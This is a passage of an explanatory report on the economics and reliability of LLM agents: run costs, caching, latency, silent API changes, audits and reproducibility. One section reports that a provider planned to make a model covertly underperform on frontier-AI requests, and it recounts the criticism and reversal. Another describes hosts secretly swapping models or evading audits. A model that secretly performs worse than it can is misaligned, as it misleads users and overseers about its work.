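The same reasoning applies to Replit. Separating the databases took little away from the agent, which can still write, run and test software on a copy. Without the separation, one wrong command in thousands of sessions was enough to delete a customer's data. Because such limits reduce capability very little, a lower rate of rule-breaking is a weak reason to remove them.

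Fixed workflows and ten-step limits restrict the agent on every task, including those it would have done correctly, so they are the limits builders have most reason to relax as models improve. A shop could let the model decide when to search past orders, ask questions and draft a decision, while keeping the same checks on `issue_refund`.

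## Why are agents expensive and slow, and how much does it matter?

Running an agent costs far more than asking a model a single question because the scaffold resends the whole history at every step. It is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Both effects are clearer in a longer job, such as fixing a software bug, than in the shop's refund, which takes only five calls.

### What a 40-step run costs

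Suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. Each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. The first call then sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fortieth 88,000. For a first prompt of S tokens, a tokens added per step and n steps, the total input is

n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2

For 40 steps, the total is 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million tokens. For 80 steps, it is 7.12 million, or 3.6 times as many. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it makes up most of the total in long runs.

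Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's frontier models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At these prices, the 40-step run costs $8.24, of which $7.84 is for input and $0.40 is for output. The run's ratio of input to output tokens is 98 to 1, which is realistic, since *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites reports of ratios near 100 to 1 for agents in production.

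The last prompt contains only 88,000 tokens, so the builder has paid for each of them about 22 times on average. With prompt caching, providers charge less for the start of a prompt when they can reuse their earlier work on it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. Over 40 steps, the agent stores each of the 88,000 tokens once, for $0.44, and reads back 1.872 million, for $0.37. Including output, the run costs $1.21.

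| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1.96 million | 7.12 million |
| Cost without caching | $8.24 | $29.28 |
| Cost with caching | $1.21 | $3.03 |

Caching cuts the bill by 85%. With caching, the 80-step run costs 2.5 times as much as the 40-step run, compared with 3.6 times without it. Output makes up a third of the bill with caching. *The Harness Effect* concludes that input makes up nearly the whole bill, which holds at full price, where input is 95% of the bill in the example.

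Output makes up an even larger share of the cost in measurements of real coding agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down token use and spending at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. At the highest effort, output was still half the cost.

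### Keeping the discount

A cached run stays cheap only if the start of the prompt doesn't change. If the scaffold puts the current time in its first line, the stored text never matches and every call costs the full price or more.

Pauses also cost money. Anthropic keeps stored text for five minutes after its last use, unless the builder pays $8 per million tokens to store it for an hour. If the agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval before its thirtieth call, storing that call's 68,000 tokens again costs $0.34. An immediate approval would have cut that to about $0.02, so the delay adds more than a quarter to the cost of the run.

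Builders can also shorten the history by splitting a task into subtasks and giving each one a fresh prompt, as Gupta and colleagues describe. Four runs of ten steps, each starting from 10,000 tokens, would send 760,000 tokens, compared with 1.96 million for a single run of forty steps. This saves $4.80 at full price but only about 12 cents with caching, before counting the extra call that makes the plan. The decision to split a task therefore now depends more on whether it helps the agent's work.

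Reorganising an agent's work can raise its cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared models on data-analysis tasks, with a plain agent and with additions. Using several coordinating agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Compaction, which replaces old history with a summary to shorten the prompt, still multiplied the cost by 1.2 to 1.8, possibly because each new summary changes the start of the prompt and the server has to store the text again.

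### From the cost of a run to the cost of a finished task

The same agent's cost varies from run to run. The Princeton team's scores imply that the cost of an agent averaging $1.21 per run would typically vary by 30 to 73 cents.

The loop makes such differences likely. If an agent takes a wrong turn and needs 60 steps instead of 40, its run costs $2.04 with caching and $17.16 without. The cost also depends on what the agent reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates an average web page at 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at 125,000. An agent that opens the paper at step 5 resends it in each of the remaining 35 calls, which adds $17.50 at full price and about $1.48 with caching. In another run, it might find the same fact on a web page, which would add about three cents with caching, and the builder doesn't know in advance which will happen.

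Failed runs also cost money. If a run costs $1.21, the agent succeeds 70% of the time and someone can spot the failures for free, a finished task costs $1.21 / 0.7 = $1.73. A cheaper setting can therefore cost more per finished task. On one of the five software bugs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort, so a low-effort run would have to cost less than half as much to break even. Rewriting the report as a structured specification raised success to 99.6% across all effort levels. On the other four bugs, agents either solved nearly everything or still had room to improve whatever the specification, so this one bug is weak evidence for a general rule.

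The largest differences in cost come from the choice of model. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the plain agent cost $8.46 per task on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 on GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, a factor of about 150 at list prices of 6 October 2026. The true gap may be larger, because GLM's usage records don't show caching and its figure is an upper bound. Part of the gap comes from how much work the models did, so a run may cost little because the agent gave up. The models that kept investigating cost $1.97 per task as a group, while those that answered too soon cost $0.18 and those that stopped early cost $0.15.

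### Why a run takes minutes

The times for an agent's steps add up, because the model can't choose its next action until it has the last result. Suppose the model takes one second to start its reply, writes 50 tokens a second, and then waits two seconds for the tool. A step with 500 tokens of output then takes 13 seconds, and 40 such steps take 8 minutes and 40 seconds. The writing speed is close to what Zhao and colleagues measured on their large models in normal serving, while the one-second and two-second delays are illustrative.

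Hidden reasoning can take longer than the rest of the run. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each action, each step takes 53 seconds and the run takes 35 minutes. Providers bill reasoning as output, so these tokens add $1.60, which more than doubles the cost of the cached run.

Slow tools cause delays that a faster model can't fix. An agent that runs a two-minute test suite ten times waits 20 minutes for the tests. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time, cause further delay when many agents run at once. A hundred copies of the 40-step run would send about 23 million input tokens a minute. When they reach the limit, the provider rejects requests and the scaffold must wait and retry. Anthropic has three standard tiers of limits and negotiates higher ones with large customers.

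Builders have several ways to save time:

- Combine steps. The refund agent can request the order and the policy in one reply, which saves a call.
- Cache the prompt. The server then doesn't have to process the old text again, so the reply starts sooner.
- Pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5 costs twice the normal price for both input and output, which would bring the cached 40-step run to $2.43.
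- Ask for less reasoning, at some risk to accuracy.

Anthropic also offers half-price processing for requests that can wait, which it handles in batches. This suits many independent questions, but a 40-step agent would need 40 batches in a row, one for each step. Anthropic doesn't offer the discount on its own hosted agents.

### Are agents getting cheaper?

The price of a token at a given level of ability has fallen. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since retired from its own API, had a list price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, almost four times that of Opus 5.5. The saving on the same text is smaller, because Anthropic's newer models split it into about 30% more tokens. The 40-step run that costs $8.24 on Opus 5.5 would have cost about $24 on Opus 4.1.

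Economists and AI researchers disagree about the overall rate. Much of the gap between the three estimates below exists because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | Falls to between a fifth and a tenth |
| Epoch AI | Cost of reaching a given level of performance by the cheapest route | Falls to a thirteenth |
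| Zhu | Price per token at constant ability, across models on sale | Falls by about 40% |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time, so their estimate includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and counts only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all models, the rate of decline fell by almost half. The evidence for agents is thin, because two of the three benchmarks consist of science and mathematics questions, and the third, the set of software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, gave only 21 data points and wide margins of error.

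Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published its estimate in September 2026. It covers the period since 2023 and uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. It estimates each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculates how the price of a given ability changed. Developers released better models at similar prices, so customers got more for the same money, although the models on sale did not get cheaper on average. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

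Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% a year. Half of the fall comes from new releases in two months, and his index didn't fall from January to July 2026. He also found signs that some models had seen benchmark questions in training, which would make new models look more capable, and so cheaper for their ability, than they are. Without the six suspect benchmarks, his estimate drops to about 30% a year.

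Zhu couldn't establish whether the price of a finished task fell. An earlier version of his paper reported a fall, but he has withdrawn that result. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

Whether an agent gets cheaper to run depends on whether its builder has a fixed task or always wants the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of a given score fell, the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A shop whose refund task stays the same can save money by moving to a cheaper model each year, provided that it retests its prompt. A software company that always switches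 to the strongest model may find its bill going up.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects this burden to persist. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves models mainly by teaching them to produce longer outputs, so users pay for the gain again on every run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. The reply suggests that each level of ability becomes affordable after a while, though this doesn't help users who need the most capable models now.

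### Compared with a person's time

For many tasks, the alternative to an agent is an employee, which makes even a $10 run look cheap. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares their costs on tasks at a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The post estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on these tasks, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. On this account, runs cost more mainly because agents now do larger jobs.

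Half of those attempts fail. If the 3% is the price of each attempt, a success costs about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of someone's time to find out which attempts failed. The result also has to be good enough. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The low price of a run saves little when an expert has to redo the work.

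Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 had no serious problem with cost or speed. The teams they interviewed said running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts involved, such as medical professionals and senior engineers, so they chose expensive frontier models. In the survey, 66% of 53 respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no explicit limit.

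In 15 of the 20 interview cases, teams could tolerate a slow agent because nobody had to wait for it. The other five needed a response in real time. The insurance-approval agent, for example, runs while clinicians do other work, and some teams processed requests hourly or overnight. Teams also reported that agents that take minutes still finish about ten times sooner than people do.

The sample leaves out companies that dropped an agent because it was too slow or expensive, so the figures understate how often cost and delay matter to builders in general. They do show that slow, expensive agents are acceptable for a large class of useful work.

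### Where cost and delay still decide

Delay matters most when someone is waiting on the telephone. Two of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases were voice agents that had to keep up with human conversation, and latency was their main difficulty. If the shop's refund agent worked by phone, it would have to look up the order and the policy before it could offer the $60. If the model took one second to start each of its three calls and one second to write each lookup request, and each lookup took half a second, the caller would hear six seconds of silence. With 500 tokens of reasoning in each model call, the silence would last 36 seconds. The agent can say it is checking the order, but the caller may still hang up if the wait is long. A builder of a voice agent may have to choose a faster model that makes more mistakes.

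Cost matters when each task is worth little and there are many of them. Suppose the kettle refund starts with 3,000 input tokens, and each call adds 300 more and produces 150 output tokens. On Opus 5.5 without caching, the five calls cost 8.7 cents, or $435 a month for 5,000 refunds. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and takes four minutes per refund would cost about $6,700 a month. A person's one-minute approval costs 33 cents, nearly four times as much as the model, so the shop would save more by requiring approval for fewer refunds than by finding a cheaper model.

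The choice of model matters at a thousand times the volume. Verint's system handles 5.3 million chats a month, which would cost about $460,000 at 8.7 cents each. On Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, they would cost about $11,500. The difference would pay for a lot of testing to see whether the small model is good enough. One team that Pan and colleagues studied, which maintains infrastructure, found hosted models too expensive at its volume and ran its own model on graphics processors that the company already had.

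Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which the example agent reaches after 46 steps. Without caching, doubling a run from 40 to 80 steps raises its cost more than twelvefold, from about $0.21 to about $2.60.

Repeated testing combines both problems, since the builder needs thousands of answers and nobody is paying for them. The 3,000 clean runs that would check the shop's confirmation rule cost $261 at 8.7 cents each, which a small company can afford. The same number of 40-step runs costs about $3,600 with caching and $24,700 without, and the builder has to pay again whenever the prompt or model changes.

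Comparing two coding agents costs even more. Running each agent ten times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified takes 10,000 runs, enough to distinguish a two-point gain from chance. At $1.21 each, the runs cost about $12,100. At 8 minutes and 40 seconds each, they would take 60 days to run one after another, so the builder has to run many at once and may reach the provider's rate limit. Running each agent once per bug costs a tenth as much, which helps explain why researchers often publish scores from one attempt.

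## Can anyone tell whether the model behind an API has changed, or repeat a study done on it?

Builders who rerun thousands of tests after every model change need to know when the model has changed. Providers announce new versions, but they also update the systems around a model without changing its name. Customers see only the answers, which vary from run to run anyway, so these updates can be hard to detect.

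### What can change behind one name

Suppose the shop's agent calls the same model name in March and in June. Several things could differ between the two months:

- Weights, the model's parameters. The provider may point the name to a newer version.
- Serving code. The software that batches requests and picks tokens may have a new routine or a new bug.
- Numerical precision. A host can store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantisation. This saves memory and slightly alters the scores.
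- Hidden instructions. The provider can add text to the prompt before it reaches the model.
- Safety filters. A separate model, called a classifier, can screen requests and block some of them.
- Routing. The provider can send a request to different hardware, or to a different model.

Calling a model by its dated name gives customers a snapshot with fixed weights, provided that the company keeps its word. OpenAI tells customers that a model pinned this way is stable and that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, quote this promise and point out that nobody has shown how far it holds. Even if the weights stay fixed, a server bug or a new safety filter can still change the answers.

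OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` code indicates some changes behind the API, but customers can't see what changed and have to trust OpenAI to issue a new code each time.

### Complaints that a model got worse

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that the company denied any significant changes after release. A July 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. Its first version reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

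Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. The March model called nearly every number prime and the June model nearly none, so the test showed a change in the model's usual answer but couldn't show a loss of skill. They also attributed a drop in the share of code that ran as delivered to a change in behavior, because the June model had started putting formatting marks around its code.

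The critics were right about the model's ability, but a scaffold that ran its code directly would still have broken. OpenAI offered the two snapshots openly under separate names, so the study gives more reason to pin a version than to suspect secret changes.

Users' impressions are weak evidence that a model has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can reject both. For pairs of models that hadn't changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* When the same voter judged the same pair again at least a month later, the rise was 2.3 points a month. The researchers checked prompts, serving and the site's interface,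 but none of these explained the trend. The rise for one model's pairs also predicted the rise for other models' pairs, which fits rising standards much better than secret downgrades of particular models.

But some complaints have turned out to be correct. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three bugs:

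- Misrouting. From 5 August, the servers sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.
- Corrupted output. From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.
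- A lost token. New code for picking tokens, also deployed on 25 August, exposed a fault that could remove the likeliest token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

In December 2024, engineers found that some servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that ran at different precisions and could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in a routine that approximately finds the most likely tokens. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on.

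Pinning a version wouldn't have helped, because all three faults were in the servers, but buying the same model through Amazon's or Google's cloud would have helped. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the corrupted output didn't affect either.

Misrouting was also worse for agents than it appears from the percentages, because a user whose request reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, so every step of a 40-step run could be misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

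Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations, privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations, and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. The shop would have done no better. Suppose its agent normally succeeds 95% of the time, and misrouting lowers that rate by ten percentage points in the runs it affects. With 16% of runs affected, overall success falls by 1.6 points, and the shop would need about 3,300 runs before the fault and 3,300 during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 0.8% affected, it would need more than a million in each period.

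OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the agent's team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A bug in the token-picking code, which made answers switch language in mid-sentence, affected under 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also compared the raw tokens reaching the model over several months and found that the server had begun to add two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions. They concluded that the line breaks did no harm, but builders could not have seen this change to the prompt.

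Anthropic had to explain itself again in April 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributes a month of complaints to three changes:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits.
2. On 26 March it shipped a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had taken its earlier steps.
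3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so builders who had written their own scaffolds saw no change, but those who used Anthropic's Agent SDK, a ready-made scaffold, got worse results from the same models.

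Some notices are less detailed than these reports. OpenAI's status page *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services on 27 October, but its opening notice left unclear whether the model's answers had got worse or only slower.

### Testing an API from outside

A customer can also look for changes without the provider's help. The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token. A change in weights or precision shifts these numbers even when the chosen token stays the same, so one token per request is enough to detect the change.

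*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even when the model is open-weight. The researchers queried 189 API endpoints (a model at a particular host) from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next. Checking one endpoint this way for a year costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details about the suspected changes, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

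A shift in log probabilities doesn't show what changed or whether it matters to an agent. Hourly testing also needs a very low rate of false alarms, because a test that wrongly reports a change once in 1,000 runs would raise about nine false alarms a year for each endpoint. The method needs log probabilities, which OpenAI withholds when its models use reasoning.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. The researchers search for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, then send those prompts repeatedly and check whether the mix of answers changes. They tested the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

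The method relies on low temperature. For two tokens whose scores differ by d, the sampling formula gives the higher one the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose a server update turns an exact tie between two tokens' logits into a gap of 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability p of the favored token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the auditor would need about 300,000 answers for an 80% chance of noticing. At temperature 0.01, p rises to 73%, and about 35 answers are enough. The auditor loses most of this advantage with models whose temperature is fixed at 1.0, such as Claude Fable 5.1.

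Another kind of audit asks whether a host serves the open-weight model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why a host might cheat. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Using 8 bits halves that, and the 70-billion-parameter version needs only 140 gigabytes. A host that secretly substitutes either one can charge the same price and run fewer machines.

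*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect whether an API host has swapped the model. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model, collects its answers to a prompt, and ranks the host's answer among them by a score. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly if the host serves the same model and bunch up if it serves another. The researchers tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Google model, with a 4-bit version secretly answering some share of the requests. The swap is harder to detect when that share is smaller. An auditor can't run this test on Claude or GPT, because there is no genuine copy to compare with.

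A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The rank-based test uses ordinary-looking prompts to try to avoid this. No such test would find a change that the provider applies only to requests on one subject, unless the auditor asked about that subject.

### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. The launch post listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) as restricted areas. When a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

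Anthropic's 319-page system card, which discloses safety information, contained a fourth restriction that the launch post left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Anthropic states that it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building infrastructure to train large models. The model would still answer, and users would not be notified of the limit.

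According to the card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, add "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or load a small set of extra parameters trained for the purpose. A customer would see the same model name in each case.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected, or a smaller share if they were unusually heavy users.

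Researchers and developers objected within hours, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the view that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly.

On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it announced that flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

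*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which also gives Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests limited by mistake).

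*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts part of this argument. Automated attacks on a safeguard try thousands of prompts and learn from each refusal, and they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But it questions why Anthropic then used visible limits for cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert similarly asked why a classifier couldn't handle AI research as well.

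Critics also disputed the claim about false positives. Users can't report a mistake they can't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it correct earlier filters. It could also widen the limits without outsiders noticing. Much safety research involves training models, and the post describes researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

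Anthropic did face a trade-off, since the visible version flagged more harmless work. A commenter on the post had a request moved to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the answers were good, so he wouldn't have known without the notice. That supports the critics' main point that users can't be expected to notice such limits from the quality of the answers.

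People learned of the restriction from a disclosure deep in Anthropic's system card, not by testing the model. Anthropic quickly removed the hidden limits, but that gave outsiders no way to detect others. Lambert wrote that the reversal didn't fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

### What it means to repeat a study

Researchers who study agents have the same problem over a longer period. Someone who repeats a published experiment might hope for any of these results:

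- The same output, word for word. On hosted models this is rarely possible, because of random sampling and batch effects.
- The same score, within the normal spread between runs. An agent that solved 64% of tasks should solve roughly 62% to 66% again.
- The same conclusion. If method A beat method B, it should do so again, even if both scores have moved.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat studies from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of 85 papers that used language models, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. The team could run only five of these. It repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of its own results.

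| Task in the original study | Published figures that fell within the range of the reruns |
|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 0 of 2 |
| Summarising code | None |
| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds |
| Parsing software logs | 25 of 32 |

The team did not fully reproduce any of the five studies, and the gaps were sometimes large. The translation study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but in the reruns it translated 45.6% to 55.3% correctly.

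Rerunning a study sometimes changed its scores but not its conclusions. Most of the regular-expression scores changed, but the trends were the same. The summarising study had proposed a better way to write prompts. In a rerun on a later version of GPT-3.5, its method still slightly beat the ordinary prompt for Java but lost to it for Python and PHP, so the conclusion no longer held in general. In the security study, precision (the share of flagged code that was actually flawed) ranged from 50% to 82% across identical runs of one prompt. The published 75% falls within that range, but so would many other results.

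These failures don't show that OpenAI secretly changed its models, because ten of the 18 sets of research code didn't specify the exact model version and the team often had to guess. For the translation study, the team had to choose a GPT-4 snapshot itself.

Retired models were a smaller obstacle than missing code and data. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to use. Among the 18 that looked runnable, at least four depended on retired models according to the paper's text, and five according to its table. Two of those papers were among the five that ran, though some of their experiments were missing. Researchers can fix missing files by publishing more carefully, but they can't restore a model that its provider has switched off.

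Model retirement is a growing obstacle to repeating studies in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for 16 months, and a third of the papers that used it came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 in December 2026, also after 16 months.

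Wolfrath and colleagues counted model retirements and didn't rerun any experiments, so 42% is the share of studies at risk, and some of those might be hard to repeat for other reasons. They read only abstracts, so they may have missed exact version names in the main text. The figure could also be too low because they treated a model as unchanged until the day it retired.

Smaller services can withdraw models much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models through one such service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When the researchers checked again on 17 August, ten were no longer available, and the first had disappeared by 16 June. The researchers saved the models' raw outputs, so others can still check their analysis, but nobody can collect new answers from those ten models through that service.

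### FireAct three years later

FireAct, a 2023 paper that listed poor reproducibility among the faults of prompted agents, now has the same problem. Its experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from July to September 2023. By the time Angermeir and colleagues ran their tests, the current version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was from January 2024, so anyone who repeated FireAct's experiments using the model name without a version date would have got a model that didn't exist when the paper came out.

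When Wolfrath and colleagues checked OpenAI's schedule in July 2026, the company planned to retire both `gpt-3.5-turbo` and `gpt-4` on 23 October. If OpenAI kept to that date, nobody can now check FireAct's scores for either model by running the paper's prompts through the API.

Researchers can still use current models to test FireAct's conclusion that fine-tuned agents beat prompted ones. But providers have since trained their models for agent work, so a different result today wouldn't show that FireAct was wrong in 2023. The paper's experiments on Meta's open Llama models are easier to repeat. However, GPT-4 wrote the training examples for those experiments, and researchers can't generate similar ones again from the original model, so they need the saved examples.

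### How far open weights help

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run it as long as suitable hardware exists, whatever its developer decides. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend these models for work that others must be able to repeat years later, and want researchers to archive the weights with the paper. Only 12% of the mentions they counted were of open-weight models.

Even when a model's weights are public, its name isn't enough to repeat a study, because hosts can run the same weights with different precision, software and settings, and can change these without notice. A study that used Llama through a paid API may therefore be nearly as hard to repeat as one that used GPT-4. The researcher would have to record the host, the precision, the software version and the exact prompt format, and most hosts don't disclose all of that.

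Researchers who run the weights themselves control these details. With a deterministic server and the same hardware and software, they can repeat a model's answers word for word. If they change the hardware, they should still get the same score within the margin of error, as long as the agent's tools and test data haven't changed. Running a model with a few billion parameters is affordable, but a 405-billion-parameter model needs 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits, which few university groups have.

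An open-weight model also can't replace a closed model when the closed model is the subject of the study. A researcher who wants to know how often Claude Fable 5.2 breaks a shop's refund policy has to test Claude Fable 5.2. The best available record is the exact version name, the dates, the full prompts and every saved trajectory. Others can use this record to check how the researcher scored the runs, but once Anthropic retires the model, they can't run it again to see whether it behaves the same way.

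## What happens when the only provider withdraws or restricts a model?

When a provider switches off a model, researchers can't repeat their studies on it, and agents that run on it stop working. The shop's scaffold would still have the order records, the refund policy and the conversation histories, but no model to choose the next step.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.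 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Buying Claude through another company's cloud had protected builders from most of the server bugs of August 2025, but it didn't protect them from an order covering the model itself. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

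The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a commercial model. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the company also says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

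The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with the three cloud platforms to follow. McCann (2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*) counts 19 days of suspension. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they needed usage credits.

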